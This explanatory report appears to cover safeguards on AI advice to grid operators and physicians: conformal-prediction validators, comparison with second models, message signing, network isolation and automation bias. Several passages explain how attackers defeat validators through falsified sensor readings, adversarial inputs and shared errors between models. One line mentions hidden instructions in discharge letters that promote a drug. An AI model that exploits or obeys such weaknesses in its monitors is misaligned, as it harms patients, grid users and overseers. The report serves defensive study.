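3. For a new case, keep every answer whose score would be no higher than the threshold. If the AI forecasts 88% for line B, the range runs from 81% to 95%.

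The validator can then be set to show the recommendation only if the whole range is below 100%. The forecast of 88% passes, but a forecast of 95% would fail because its range would reach 102%.

The guarantee is

P(the true answer lies in the set) ≥ 1 − α

and it follows from counting. If the new case comes from the same source as the 999 old ones, its score is equally likely to take any of the 1,000 places when all the scores are put in order. It falls at or below the threshold if it takes one of the first 950 places, and the chance of that is 950 in 1,000, or 95%. Nothing in this argument requires the AI to be good. A poor model has larger errors, so its ranges are wider and less useful, but they contain the truth just as often.

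The method also works for answers that aren't numbers. For a diagnosis, the score can be one minus the probability the model assigned to the correct illness. The set then contains every illness whose probability is at least one minus the threshold. A validator might show the model's advice when the set contains a single illness and otherwise leave the case to the physician.

Guaranteeing a very low error rate takes a lot of data. The rank can't be higher than n, the number of calibration cases, so α must be at least 1/(n+1). Feldman and colleagues calibrated each version of their flight monitor on 50 unsafe flights, so they can't guarantee a miss rate below 1 in 51, or about 2%. A guarantee of 1 in 1,000 would need 999 unsafe flights. A simulator can produce that many, but the operating records of a real grid or aircraft probably don't contain enough cases.

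### What the 95% leaves out

The guarantee is an average over all cases, and the errors may all fall in one kind of case. For example, 95% of switching steps might happen in ordinary weather and 5% in storms like the one the operator faces in the grid example. Ranges that were always right in ordinary weather and always wrong in storms would still be right 95% of the time.

Golkar, Alves de Oliveira and Alipour (2026), in *Forecast lead time and the timing of crew deployment*, used AI weather models to predict how severe power outages would be in each US county, with ranges meant to contain the true value 90% of the time. The ranges were about right overall but contained the true value in only 47.6% of tropical cyclone events. No major hurricane had reached the US mainland in the year they used for calibration, and three did in the test year.

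Calibrating separately for each type of hazard fixed most of the shortfall and made the ranges only 11% wider. But the weather records assign a hazard type after the event, so a utility couldn't use this correction when it needed the forecast. Adding another year of data made coverage worse. The model had been trained on that year, so its errors there were presumably too small to be representative.

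Average coverage can also mislead when the validator withholds some outputs. Out of 1,000 cases, about 50 sets will miss the true answer. If the validator shows only the 400 cases with the narrowest sets, all 50 misses could be among them, and 12.5% of the sets behind the displayed advice would be wrong. Angelopoulos and Bates recommend measuring coverage separately for sets of different sizes, which would reveal this problem.

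Which calibration cases happen to be chosen matters less. With 999 cases and a target of 95%, the long-run coverage will usually be between about 93.6% and 96.4%, but with 99 cases it could easily be as low as 90%.

Drift breaks the coverage guarantee because new cases no longer resemble the old ones. *Diagnosing Conformal Prediction Failures Under Distribution Shift* (Lee, 2026) studied eight supply chain prediction tasks during the COVID-19 pandemic. Lee trained the models on data up to February 2020, calibrated them on the following months, and tested them on the period after July. The target coverage was 90%, and coverage fell by 0.1 percentage points on one task and by 77.1 on another.

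Standard drift detectors flagged all eight tasks, so they could not be used to identify which models had failed. Coverage tended to fall most on tasks where the model relied heavily on a single input. In the worst case, one input accounted for 54% of the total importance. One exception was a model that drew 43% from one input but lost almost no coverage.

One remedy is adaptive conformal prediction, which re-estimates the error level from recent results so that the ranges widen after a run of misses. *Safety Monitoring for Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems in Out-of-Distribution Scenarios* (2025) uses this method. Over a long period, it gives the right coverage however the data change. But a storm may end before the ranges have adjusted, and Lee found that the adjusted sets became much less informative under severe drift.

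Adjustment also depends on learning the true answer each time. When an operator rejects a switching step, nobody finds out what the loading would have been, so the utility's records contain outcomes only for the advice that operators accepted.

A deliberate attack can do more damage than drift because the attacker chooses the cases. *Robust Conformal Intrusion Detection via Traffic-Aware Calibration and Attack-Orbit Invariance* (2026) explains why coverage can then fall to zero. The threshold comes from scores on unaltered data, so if an attacker can always push the true answer's score above it, the prediction set never contains the true answer.

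In the earlier attack on line B, the AI forecast 88% when the real result would be 108%, an error of 20 points. With a threshold of 7 points, the validator calculates a range of 81% to 95%, which excludes the real result, and shows the recommendation.

In *Ensuring Calibration Robustness in Split Conformal Prediction Under Adversarial Attacks*, Qian and Xing (2025) propose calibrating on deliberately altered inputs. They found that coverage under attack varied predictably with the strength of the alterations, and that one setting could hold coverage near its target across a range of attack strengths. The designer still has to anticipate that range. Protection can also block sound advice. A threshold of 20 points would have stopped the bad advice about line B, but it would also withhold every sound recommendation with a forecast of 80% or more.

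### Comparison with other models and sources

A validator can also put the same question to a second model and flag the output if the two answers differ. This catches an error unless the second model makes the same one. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of 71 language models to about 14,000 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had chosen at random among the wrong options. In a larger comparison of 349 models, they did so 42% of the time, compared with 13% for random choice.

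Models from the same company or with the same underlying architecture shared more errors. More accurate models also shared more errors, even when both their companies and architectures differed. This makes choosing a validator harder, because the best available models are likely to share the most errors.

*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that models that got a question wrong picked the same wrong option 87% of the time. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, compared with 90.5% for the best single model. At least one model was right on 98.4% of questions, but the vote didn't show which model was right.

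AI models also tend to make similar errors in numerical forecasts. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared models from three companies on 568 forecasting questions. The models' errors had an average correlation of 0.77, compared with a typical 0.1 to 0.3 among human forecasters.

Adding more models helps less than one might expect. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asked nine models from seven developers to judge how pairs of sentences relate, for example whether one follows from the other. The average correlation between their errors was 0.391. A standard formula converts this into the number of independent votes that would carry as much information:

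effective votes = k ÷ (1 + (k − 1) × correlation) = 9 ÷ (1 + 8 × 0.391) ≈ 2.2

At that correlation, even an unlimited number of models would be worth only about 2.6 votes, and three models would be worth 1.7.

All nine models gave the same answer for 319 of the 1,000 pairs, and that answer was wrong for 29 of them. A validator that passed only unanimous answers would have withheld 681 answers, and 9% of the answers it passed would still have been wrong. Nine independent judges of the same accuracy would almost never have agreed on a wrong answer. The task somewhat exaggerates the problem because Kohli took the majority view of 100 people as the correct answer. People often disagree about such sentences, so some of these "errors" may be reasonable readings.

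Models also fail together on mathematics problems, which have definite answers. In *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, Chen (2026) tested 67 models, including the leading ones of June 2026, and all of them got the same 17 of 330 problems (5.2%) wrong. A method that picks one of the models' answers could therefore be right on at most 94.8% of the problems. On science questions without multiple-choice options, all the models tested failed together on 12.7% of the questions.

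For a validator, however, it matters whether the models fail in the same way. If two models give different wrong answers to a mathematics problem, comparing them still reveals an error. Chen's figures give an upper limit on how often a vote can find the right answer, but they don't show how often a comparison would miss a wrong one. The rates at which models choose the same wrong option are more useful for that.

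If a second model is also wrong on 12 of the 20 wrong recommendations from the earlier calculation, the catch rate depends on how often it repeats the first model's mistake. If it does so 60% of the time, about seven errors pass and the catch rate is 65%. At 87%, about ten pass and the catch rate is roughly 50%. Neither repeat rate comes from advice to grid operators or physicians, so the real figures could be higher or lower.

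Changing what a validator checks for may help more than changing the model it uses. Shin, for example, had a second model look specifically for missing critical findings. A validator can also leave a disagreement for the operator to resolve, as in a trial that showed physicians a rating from three models.

The other source can be a second meter instead of a model. Line B may have a meter at each end, and the two should show nearly the same flow. In the attack, the falsified meter shows 247 MW, while the true flow is 327 MW. A validator that compares the two readings finds a gap of 80 MW, far more than the line would normally lose. This check is much simpler than a language model and, in this case, much more useful. An attacker could defeat it by falsifying both meters, which is easier if both report through the same device.

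### Errors that pass every kind of check

A recommendation can pass all five checks and still be wrong, because none of them tests whether a better option exists. Suppose the AI recommends cutting off 5,000 households to relieve line A, when opening the breaker would have been enough. The command is valid, the simulation shows every line within its limits, the grid remains recoverable, and the forecast is well within its usual accuracy. If the maintenance record wrongly lists the breaker as out of service, a second model that reads the same record may well recommend the same cut.

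Rule checks on medical advice have the same weakness. They would not reject the blood-pressure drug that hidden instructions promoted in the discharge letters, because it is a real drug.

Validators also need an output to check, and the AI in the grid example gives none for line C. A utility can avoid this gap by running the power-flow calculation on every new set of readings, whether or not the AI has made a recommendation. That amounts to a separate alarm system, which needs its own limits and data.

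A validator can itself cause an omission. If the AI correctly warns about line C and the validator blocks the warning, the operator sees nothing unless the display reports that something was blocked. Uncertainty checks are especially likely to block correct warnings in unusual situations, where the model's training data includes few similar cases and a warning may matter most.

False data can get past several checks at once if they share data, design or assumptions, which engineers call a common-cause failure. The false reading of 247 MW for line B is a normal value, so it passes a range check. The simulation starts from it and predicts 88%. The runtime monitor shows spare capacity on the grid, conformal prediction gives a range below 100%, and a second model with the same data gives a similar result to the first. Falsified solar telemetry misled Xia's automated checker in the same way. In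 the grid example, only the comparison with the meter at the far end of line B would flag the error, because it is the only check that uses a different measurement.

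## Protecting the path from the model to the display

A validator checks a recommendation's content. A secure channel then lets the operator's display verify the recommendation's origin, integrity and freshness when it arrives.

### One message, step by step

Suppose the AI's server in the grid example shares a secret key, which is a long random number, with the computer that runs the control-room display. At 14:01 the two computers handle the recommendation as follows:

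1. The server writes a message containing its own name, a sequence number (4,817), the time and the text "open breaker 7".
2. It puts the message and the key through a mathematical function called a message authentication code (MAC). The result is a short string of bits, the authentication tag.
3. The server sends the message and the tag, but not the key.
4. The display computer calculates the tag again from the message it received and its own copy of the key. If the two tags differ, it rejects the message.
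5. If they match, it checks that the sequence number is higher than the last one it accepted and that the time is recent.

In short,

tag = MAC(key, sender + sequence number + time + recommendation)

where the plus signs mean that the server joins the items end to end. Changing breaker 7 to breaker 9 would change the tag unpredictably, and nobody can work out the new tag without the key. Many communication systems already add a checksum, which also depends on the whole message but uses no key. A checksum catches random noise on the line, but anyone who alters the message on purpose can calculate a new one.

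If somebody replays yesterday's recommendation to open breaker 7, its tag will be correct but its sequence number will be too low. A message held back for fifteen minutes is harder to detect because it may still carry the next number in the sequence. The receiving computer can then detect the delay only from the message's timestamp, and only if the two computers' clocks agree. Infrastructure operators often set their clocks by satellite navigation, so a false satellite signal could make an old message look new.

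A tag also can't reveal a message that never arrives. To address this, the server can send a short authenticated message every few seconds, even when it has nothing to recommend, so that a gap in the messages raises an alarm. In the grid example, these messages would show that the link to the AI works, but not that line C is safe.

### Shared keys and digital signatures

When two computers share a key, either can create valid tags, so an investigator who finds a tagged message in the control room's log can't tell from the tag which one made it. If ten displays share one key, somebody who breaks into any of them can forge advice to the other nine.

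A digital signature avoids this by using two keys. The sender signs with a private key, and everyone else verifies with the matching public key, which can't create signatures. An attacker who broke into one display therefore couldn't forge advice to the others.

A signature also remains useful when people forward a message. In the FAA's SMART system, recommendations pass from specialists in Washington to the command center and then to individual facilities. If each link had its own shared key, a facility could use the tag only to verify that the command center had sent the message. With the specialists' signature, the facility could verify what they originally wrote.

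Signatures take more computing than tags, and receivers need to know which public key belongs to whom. Organisations usually manage this with certificates, signed statements that tie a public key to a device for a limited time. Somebody has to issue and renew the certificates, and revoke them when a key leaks.

Tags and signatures leave a message readable unless it is also encrypted. Help Net Security's *Why secure OT protocols still struggle to catch on* describes CISA guidance from February 2026, based on interviews with operators in five industries. Many of them assumed that secure communication meant encrypting everything, and worried that they would no longer be able to monitor their own networks. Signing without encryption would let them keep monitoring. A grid recommendation needs integrity more than secrecy, while hospital advice needs both.

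It also matters which component signs. If the validator signs what it passes and the display accepts only the validator's signature, a rejected recommendation can't reach the screen as approved advice. If the AI's server signs instead, somebody who can bypass the validator could deliver a rejected recommendation with a valid signature.

### Keeping the AI from becoming a way into the plant

An intruder who takes over the AI's server may be able to use its connection to reach the equipment. CISA and its partners therefore recommend that the plant push data out to the AI rather than give the AI standing access to the plant's network. Where data must cross into business networks, they advise one-way transfer through a staging area that staff can audit.

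*Secure connectivity principles for Operational Technology (OT)*, which the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) wrote with many of the same agencies, describes one such design. The plant keeps its readings in a database called a historian and copies them over a one-way link to a second historian in a buffer zone between the plant and the office network. Outside systems query the copy and never connect to the plant.

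Software settings can make a link one-way, but a later mistake in those settings can undo this. A data diode is hardware that physically allows data to flow in only one direction. NCSC warns that a diode ensures only the direction of the flow. It would still pass the false reading for line B to the AI.

The AI's advice has to get back to the operator. CISA and its partners give the example of an AI that advises on maintenance and has read-only access to plant data. They say its monitoring displays should ideally be part of the operators' existing screens. This is convenient, but it means that if the AI runs outside the plant network, its output needs a path back in.

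The simplest alternative is a second screen that isn't connected to the plant. The operator reads the advice there and enters the switching step on the control system by hand. This takes longer and allows copying mistakes. But an intruder on the AI's server has no path to the readings on the control screen, so the operator can still use them to check the advice.

The other option is a gateway that admits only messages in a fixed format. NCSC advises checking data at such boundaries against a definition of what is allowed and rejecting everything else. For the strongest version, it expects hardware to check a message's structure before any software on the plant's side reads it. "Open breaker 7" fits a fixed format easily, but a language model's free-text explanation doesn't. A utility that wants explanations may be better off with the second screen.

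CISA and its partners also recommend logging the AI's inputs and outputs under an identity separate from those of people and other machines. After the attack on line B, the ordinary log would record only that a qualified operator opened the breaker. The AI's log would record what it had recommended at 14:01 and which readings it had used. That log wouldn't prevent the overload, but investigators could use it to trace the overload to the false reading.

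### Why many safety systems lack authentication

Aircraft radio systems have almost no basic security mechanisms, as Smith, Strohmeier and colleagues explain in *A View from the Cockpit* (2020). The systems' designers guarded against random mechanical, electronic and human failures, but not against deliberately false signals.

One example is the Traffic Collision Avoidance System (TCAS), which became mandatory in 1993 on aircraft with more than 30 seats. It sends radio queries to the transponders of nearby aircraft and calculates from the replies whether any will come too close. It first warns the pilots of traffic. If the other aircraft keeps approaching, TCAS tells the pilots to climb, descend or hold their vertical speed, and they must comply within seconds. The two aircraft's systems coordinate these instructions automatically.

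CISA's *Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System (TCAS) II* (January 2025) described two weaknesses. False location data could make nonexistent aircraft appear on the display and trigger instructions to avoid them, and CISA listed no remedy for this. A false ground-station message could switch off avoidance instructions on aircraft with older transponders. A newer transponder or TCAS's successor, ACAS X, would prevent this. Both weaknesses can be exploited in a laboratory, but CISA considered exploitation elsewhere unlikely and knew of no publicly reported cases.

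Authentication would be hard to add to TCAS even if every new aircraft supported it. TCAS would still have to prevent collisions with older aircraft that can't sign their replies, so it couldn't safely ignore unsigned replies until the whole fleet had changed. Until then, a forger could leave out the signature.

Guidance from the Instrument Landing System cannot carry an authentication tag because it isn't sent as a message. The system transmits overlapping beams marked with tones of 90 and 150 hertz, and the aircraft compares their strengths to determine whether it is left or right of the runway's centreline and above or below the correct path. Pilots or software can only check this guidance against another source, such as altitude, distance or satellite position.

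Secure versions of common industrial communication protocols have existed since the early 2000s. According to Help Net Security, operators told CISA that upgrading a component for secure communication could cost as much as buying the component had. Some electrical protection messages must also arrive within 3 milliseconds, and operators feared that older devices couldn't sign them fast enough. In some organisations, field staff manage the devices and security staff manage the certificates, but nobody is fully responsible for renewing the certificates.

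The objection that signing messages takes too long hardly applies to advice, because a few milliseconds make no difference to an operator who has fourteen minutes. A utility could sign its AI's recommendations long before it replaced the equipment in its substations, but the readings behind those recommendations would still arrive over the old, unauthenticated links. A gateway can wrap the old traffic in a secure connection, but anyone with access to the link between the sensor and the gateway could still alter a reading.

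### Authenticated satellite navigation

Satellite navigation also began without authentication for civilian users, and Europe's Galileo system is now adding it. A shared key won't work for a public broadcast because every receiver would hold the key, and any receiver's owner could use it to forge signals. Signing everything would take too much room. Each participating satellite has 600 bits every 30 seconds for authentication data, and one signature of the type Galileo uses takes 512 bits.

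Galileo's solution, Open Service Navigation Message Authentication (OSNMA), combines tags with signatures. The satellite first broadcasts its navigation data with a tag made using a key that is still secret. Later it broadcasts the key, and the receiver uses it to check the tag. Attackers cannot then use the key to forge data, because receivers no longer accept new data tagged with it.

The receiver must also know that the key is genuine. The keys form a chain in which applying a fixed function to each key gives the one before it. Once the receiver has verified one key with a digital signature, it can check all later keys by applying the function.

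According to *OSNMA definition, status and future developments* (Simon, 2026), receivers don't have to store any secret, but they must protect their copies of the public keys from alteration. They check 40 bits of tag for each set of data, so a random guess would succeed about once in 1.1 trillion attempts. They also need a roughly correct clock, because a receiver whose clock is too far behind would accept data forged with a key that is already public. A separate type of tag serves receivers with less accurate clocks.

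OSNMA became operational on 24 July 2025. The European GNSS Service Centre's *Celebrating one year of Galileo OSNMA* (2026) reports that several manufacturers have built it into professional receivers. Since December 2025, every newly registered truck and bus in the EU must have an OSNMA-enabled tachograph, which records driving times. OSNMA can expose false navigation data, but it can't stop anyone from transmitting it or protect against jamming, which drowns the signal in noise.

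OSNMA also authenticates only the navigation message, which gives the satellites' orbits and clock times, and not how long each signal took to arrive. A receiver needs both to calculate its position. If somebody delayed a genuine signal, the message would still pass the check but the calculated position would be wrong.

Galileo's planned Signal Authentication Service is designed to protect the measurement of the signal's travel time by encrypting a ranging signal. The European GNSS Service Centre's *Galileo Signal Authentication Service underway* (2025) explains that users download parts of the signal's code in a file encrypted with future OSNMA keys. When the satellites broadcast a key, the receiver can decrypt the code and measure the encrypted signal, again without storing any secret.

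On 16 September 2026, receivers in Norway and the Netherlands used encrypted signals from five satellites to calculate their positions. The Norwegian receiver did so during a public exercise with deliberate interference. ESA's *Galileo's first civil authenticated position fix under spoofing conditions* (2026) says that the service will be validated in 2027, before it becomes operational. Galileo does not yet authenticate the navigation data that GPS satellites broadcast, though this is planned.

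### Signing medical images at capture

Hospitals could apply the same idea to the images that physicians and AI systems read. *Deepfake X-Rays Fool Radiologists and AI* (2026), a release from the Radiological Society of North America, describes a study by Mickael Tordjman and colleagues in which radiologists often failed to recognise AI-generated X-rays. The release recommends that, when an image is captured, the imaging equipment automatically attach a cryptographic signature linked to the technologist. It also suggests invisible watermarks that embed identity data in the image.

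With a signature, the viewing software could detect any later change to the image, however realistic. This is much easier than judging whether a fracture looks too clean. But the study tested only people and AI models, so it doesn't show how well signatures would work in a hospital.

The signature would have to cover the patient's identity and the time as well as the pixels. Otherwise, somebody could file one patient's genuine X-ray under another patient's name and it would still pass the check. Ordinary processing, such as compressing or cropping an image, breaks the signature. The hospital could keep the signed original and have the processing software sign each new version, but it would then have to trust that software too. Older images would have no signature, so for many years a missing signature would be only weak evidence that an image was fake.

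### Authentic but wrong

A valid signature shows who sent the advice, not that the advice is right. In the attack on line B, the server would sign the AI's bad recommendation, the display would correctly verify the signature, and line B would still overload.

The channel fails in a similar way whenever the attacker controls something at either end of it:

| What the attacker controls | Why the check still passes | What could expose the bad advice |
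|---|---|---|
| A sensor | The server signs advice based on the false reading | A separate meter, such as the one at the far end of line B |
| The model | The server signs whatever the model recommends | A simulation that uses correct data |
| The signing key | The attacker's own messages carry valid signatures | A comparison with a separate log of what the AI recommended |
| The display computer | It verifies the true message and then shows a different one | A second screen or a telephone call |

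Special hardware can keep an intruder from copying a signing key, but an intruder who controls the server may still be able to make the hardware sign false messages. Operators therefore need a way to revoke a key quickly. Galileo can renew or revoke keys through the satellite signal, and it put a new public key into use in December 2025.

Falsified displays are a practical concern, since the hackers described in the FBI's advisory altered what operators saw on their screens. A signature checked by the compromised computer would not have helped.

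If the screen shows a green tick and the word "verified", an operator may think that somebody has checked the advice. A label such as "Sent by the grid assistant at 14:01" would be more accurate, because it is limited to what the signature supports.

### What to do when the check fails

A check can fail even when the data is genuine. Researchers at the Finnish Geospatial Research Institute recorded satellite signals in eastern Estonia during real jamming near a conflict zone. According to the abstract in RNTF's *Galileo ONSMA impacted by jamming* (2026), the receiver never completely lost track of the satellites, but Galileo's OSNMA authentication failed for some of them, although nobody was sending false signals. A receiver that used only authenticated data would have discarded genuine data when reception was already poor.

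Certificates cause the same problem in industrial plants. Operators told CISA they feared that an expired certificate could block a critical safety message, and some considered not enforcing expiry dates at first. CISA's *Secure by Demand* (2025), a buyer's guide to operational technology, recommends certificates that fail "loudly" but let critical processes continue. As an interim measure, a system could log an expired certificate without stopping communication. For an advisory system, a log entry isn't enough, because the operator needs to see the warning beside the advice.

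If the certificate in the grid example expired at midnight, a system that fails silent would show the operator nothing at 14:01, and the operator might not find a remedy before line A disconnects. A system that showed the message marked as unverified would give the operator enough time to test it in the simulator, but it would also let a forger without the key put messages on the screen.

Which policy is better depends on how many unverified messages are forged. Suppose that acting on genuine advice is worth 1 unit, acting on forged advice costs 10, and the operator rejects 60% of forgeries and follows all genuine advice. If p is the share of unverified messages that are forged, showing them is worthwhile when

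(1 − p) × 1 > p × 40% × 10

which is true when p is below 20%. If the forgeries are so plausible that the operator rejects none, the limit falls to about 9%. In a normal year, nearly all failed checks may come from expired certificates and poor connections, which favours showing the messages. During a known intrusion, the utility should probably withhold them.

The system can also respond differently to each kind of failure. If the signature matches but the certificate has just expired, the message is unaltered and very likely genuine, so the display could show it with a warning. If the signature doesn't match, the display could withhold the recommendation, alert the operator that a message failed the check and request it again from the server. The display could show a late message with its age and the Last Time To Decide.

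If the display shows unsigned messages, an attacker can send false advice without the signing key. If it rejects every message that fails the signature check, an attacker can block good advice by corrupting it in transit. When a message is rejected, the operator should at least see that it was blocked and have another way to get the advice, such as a telephone line to whoever runs the AI.

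## How often operators catch ordinary AI errors

The operator is the last check on a wrong recommendation that gets past the validator. In two experiments, physicians reached the right answer in roughly 20% to 60% of cases where the AI's advice was wrong, although they had the information they needed to judge every case themselves. Trials closer to ordinary practice have been more encouraging, and in some of them people made fewer mistakes with AI than without it. These findings are compatible because the number of mistakes depends on both how often the AI is wrong and how many of its errors people catch.

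Most of this evidence comes from medicine, where researchers can compare a physician's answer with a known diagnosis, and none comes from a power control room.

### Why people miss errors they could find

According to Sánchez's (2026) review of AI in diagnosis, *Augmentation or erosion?*, aviation researchers were the first to describe automation bias, and medical researchers later documented it among physicians using decision-support software. The cockpit was a natural place to find it because pilots spend long periods monitoring equipment that rarely fails.

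Operators miss errors partly because checking takes effort. In the grid example, the operator can accept the advice with a click, but testing it in the simulator takes several minutes. *Bias in the Loop* (Beck, Eckman and colleagues, 2025) measured the effect of extra effort in an experiment with 2,784 people in the United States, recruited online. Each person reviewed ten carbon dioxide figures that an AI had supposedly extracted from tables in company reports. The researchers had made some of the figures wrong. Some participants only had to mark a wrong figure, while others also had to supply the correct one, which was in the table. The people with the extra work accepted more wrong figures. A bonus for accuracy had no consistent effect.

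People who use a mostly correct system also learn that checking rarely finds an error. If 2% of recommendations are wrong, an operator who tests each one in the simulator finds an error once in 50 runs. At five minutes a run, that is more than four hours of work for each error found. A new operator who checks the first 30 recommendations has a 55% chance (0.98³⁰) of finding nothing wrong. The checks may still be worth the time, since an overloaded line can do harm that far outweighs four hours of work, but the operator won't learn that from experience. If the AI improves until only 0.2% of its recommendations are wrong, the operator will find one error in 500 runs.

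Beck and colleagues cite research in which people relied more on a system, and made more errors, when they saw its strengths before its weaknesses. An operator who starts using an AI in calm weather and meets its first serious error in a storm would see them in that order.

Finally, seeing an answer first narrows the search, because people tend to stay close to an initial suggestion. Psychologists call this anchoring. An operator who reads "open breaker 7" is likely to ask whether that would work. Without the suggestion, the operator would have to ask what could relieve line A, and might notice line C while doing so. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (Ziadeh and Knoche, 2025) cites research in which people relied more on an AI when they saw its recommendation before forming their own view. Time pressure makes anchoring worse, according to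 work cited by Beck and colleagues.

These effects don't depend on the advice coming from a computer. Beck and colleagues drew part of their theory from survey research, where a person checking how someone else has classified an answer tends to agree with the existing classification. Sánchez describes an experiment in which physicians received the same wrong advice, labelled as the work of either an AI or a human expert. The advice reduced their accuracy by a similar amount under both labels.

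Anchoring also makes having several reviewers less protective. Beck and colleagues warn that agreement between reviewers can overstate quality when all of them have seen the same AI suggestion. In the FAA's SMART system, successive approvals of a reroute are better evidence that it is sound if at least one office worked out a plan before seeing the recommendation.

### Wrong suggestions in mammography

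*Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, 2023) reports one of the clearest measurements of automation bias among professionals. In the study, 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms and assigned each a BI-RADS category, a standard rating that helps physicians decide what to do next. For each mammogram, they saw a suggested category that supposedly came from an AI. The suggested category was correct for the first ten mammograms, which gave the radiologists a reason to trust the system, and wrong for 12 of the next 40.

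| Radiologists | Number | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 11 | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 11 | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 5 | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Across all 27 radiologists, about 27% of the ratings were correct when the suggestion was wrong. The radiologists may have caught somewhat more of the wrong suggestions than this, because a rating also counted as incorrect if the radiologist rejected the suggested category but chose another wrong one.

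The drop of 60 percentage points among inexperienced radiologists probably overstates the harm from wrong suggestions, because the baseline is cases with right suggestions, which presumably helped. A comparison with radiologists working alone would be fairer, but everyone in the experiment received suggestions.

Experience helped, though the figure for very experienced readers comes from only five people. RSNA's *AI Bias May Impair Radiologist Accuracy on Mammogram* (2023) reports that these five, who averaged more than 15 years of experience, still gave the wrong rating more than half the time when the AI's suggestion was wrong. Inexperienced radiologists were particularly likely to follow a suggested category that was too high, an error that can lead to unnecessary tests. The radiologists also read faster as the experiment went on, which could reflect growing trust in the suggestions or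 just practice.

A more recent experiment by Taib and colleagues (2026), which Sánchez reviews, tracked the eye movements of ten breast-screening readers from Britain's National Health Service as they read 60 examinations with and without AI prompts. The readers typically found 71% of the cancers that the AI had missed when they worked without it, but only 39% when they worked with it. The radiology news site AuntMinnie reports in *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* that readers looked at these cancers less often and more briefly when they had the AI.

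These were omission errors, like the operator's failure to notice line C. The readers had the whole image in front of them both times, but they spent less time on the relevant part when they used the AI. Because this study compares the same people with and without AI, it gives a better estimate of the harm than the BI-RADS experiment. But it had only ten readers, and the researchers deliberately chose cases with many AI errors.

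### Diagnostic advice from language models

Physicians who know about the weaknesses of AI can still be misled by it. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (Qazi, Ali and colleagues, NEJM AI, May 2026) reports a trial conducted in the summer of 2025 with 44 physicians in Pakistan. All of them had completed a 20-hour course on language models that covered how to evaluate a model's output critically.

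Each physician had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases, or about twelve and a half minutes per case, close to the grid operator's fourteen. They could choose to consult recommendations from GPT-4o, an OpenAI model. Half of the physicians could see the model's original recommendations. The other half could see versions in which the researchers had planted serious errors for three of the six cases.

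Three other physicians, who did not know who had received which advice, scored the answers on the diagnoses considered, the evidence for and against them, and the proposed next steps. The average score was 84.9% with error-free advice and 73.3% with planted errors, a gap of 14 percentage points after statistical adjustment. The participating physicians' first-choice diagnosis was right in 90.5% of cases with error-free advice and 76.1% with planted errors.

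These averages include the three cases in which both groups received sound advice. If the two groups did equally well on those three, the first-choice diagnosis was right in the following share of the cases with a planted error:

2 × 76.1% − 90.5% = 61.7%

The catch rate was probably lower than 61.7%, because some of the right answers presumably came from physicians who had not read the wrong advice. About 70% of the participants consulted the model, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*.

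The trial can't show whether the course helped. As Sánchez points out, all the participants had taken it, and untrained physicians might have done worse. GPT-4o is no longer a leading model, but its age matters little here because the researchers planted the errors themselves.

In *Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases*, Yu, Chen and colleagues (2025) asked 28 physicians at a Chinese hospital to diagnose five real patients with rare blood diseases. Each physician gave a first diagnosis from the admission record alone, a second after seeing ten possible diagnoses from OpenAI's o1 model, and a third after reading the model's reasoning. Junior physicians and those from other specialties improved so much with the list that the researchers could no longer detect a significant difference between them and the blood specialists.

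When the model's list omitted the right diagnosis, the physicians' answers usually stayed the same or got worse, and reading the model's reasoning didn't help. The odds of no improvement were about 46 times as high as with a list that included the right diagnosis, but this estimate is very uncertain, with a plausible range from 6 to nearly 6,000. It also exaggerates how much the model misled physicians, because they couldn't get the right diagnosis from a list that omitted it, and those who sensibly ignored the list would also show no improvement.

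The physicians rated the faulty lists as less useful, but the researchers had already told them the true diagnosis, so the ratings don't show that anyone noticed the fault in time.

The physicians who knew least about blood diseases gained the most from the AI. A hospital has the strongest reason to give these physicians an advisory system, but they are also the least able to recognise a bad list.

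### When people work better with AI

The most encouraging trial of language-model advice, *A large language model for complex cardiology care* (O'Sullivan, Palepu and colleagues, 2026), used the records of 107 real patients with suspected inherited heart disease. Two general cardiologists from a pool of nine assessed each patient, one with help from AMIE, an experimental Google system. AMIE wrote an assessment from the test reports, and that cardiologist could ask it questions in a chat.

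Subspecialists then judged the cardiologists' assessments without knowing which ones had involved AMIE. They found clinically significant errors in 13.1% of the assessments with AMIE and 24.3% of those without it. Important content was missing from 17.8% of the assessments with AMIE and 37.4% of those without it.

The cardiologists reported that AMIE hallucinated in about 8% of cases, and they considered the hallucination clinically significant in 6.5%. In one case, AMIE described an abnormality of the heart muscle that the imaging report didn't mention, and it withdrew the claim when the cardiologist asked about it. In another, AMIE concluded that one of two conflicting measurements of the heart's pumping must be wrong. The patient's chart showed that both were right, because the patient had been treated between the tests. AMIE had no access to that information, so only a person with a second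 source could find the error.

The trial by O'Sullivan and colleagues doesn't establish their conclusion that cardiologists identify most hallucinations, because the only count came from the cardiologists themselves and leaves out any they missed. A form also asked them after each case whether the AI had hallucinated or left anything out, so they soon knew what to look for. Control room operators may never get such a reminder.

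The fall in clinically significant errors is better evidence because it doesn't depend on what the cardiologists noticed. AMIE's help outweighed its mistakes. But the subspecialists came from the centre where the developers had refined AMIE, and nobody used the assessments to treat a patient.

Ziadeh and Knoche suggest that studies of automation bias disagree partly because they differ in who takes part and what task they do. Among the studies they reviewed of AI assistance with data analysis, nine found automation bias and four did not. In those four, experts did tasks that matched their own work. Five of the studies that found bias used paid online workers with no stake in the tasks, which included predicting whether a criminal would reoffend. Two others gave people with specialist knowledge unfamiliar work, such as labelling medical articles by topic. Three studies of experts on realistic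 tasks found much weaker evidence of bias. These counts don't quite add up, but the pattern is fairly clear.

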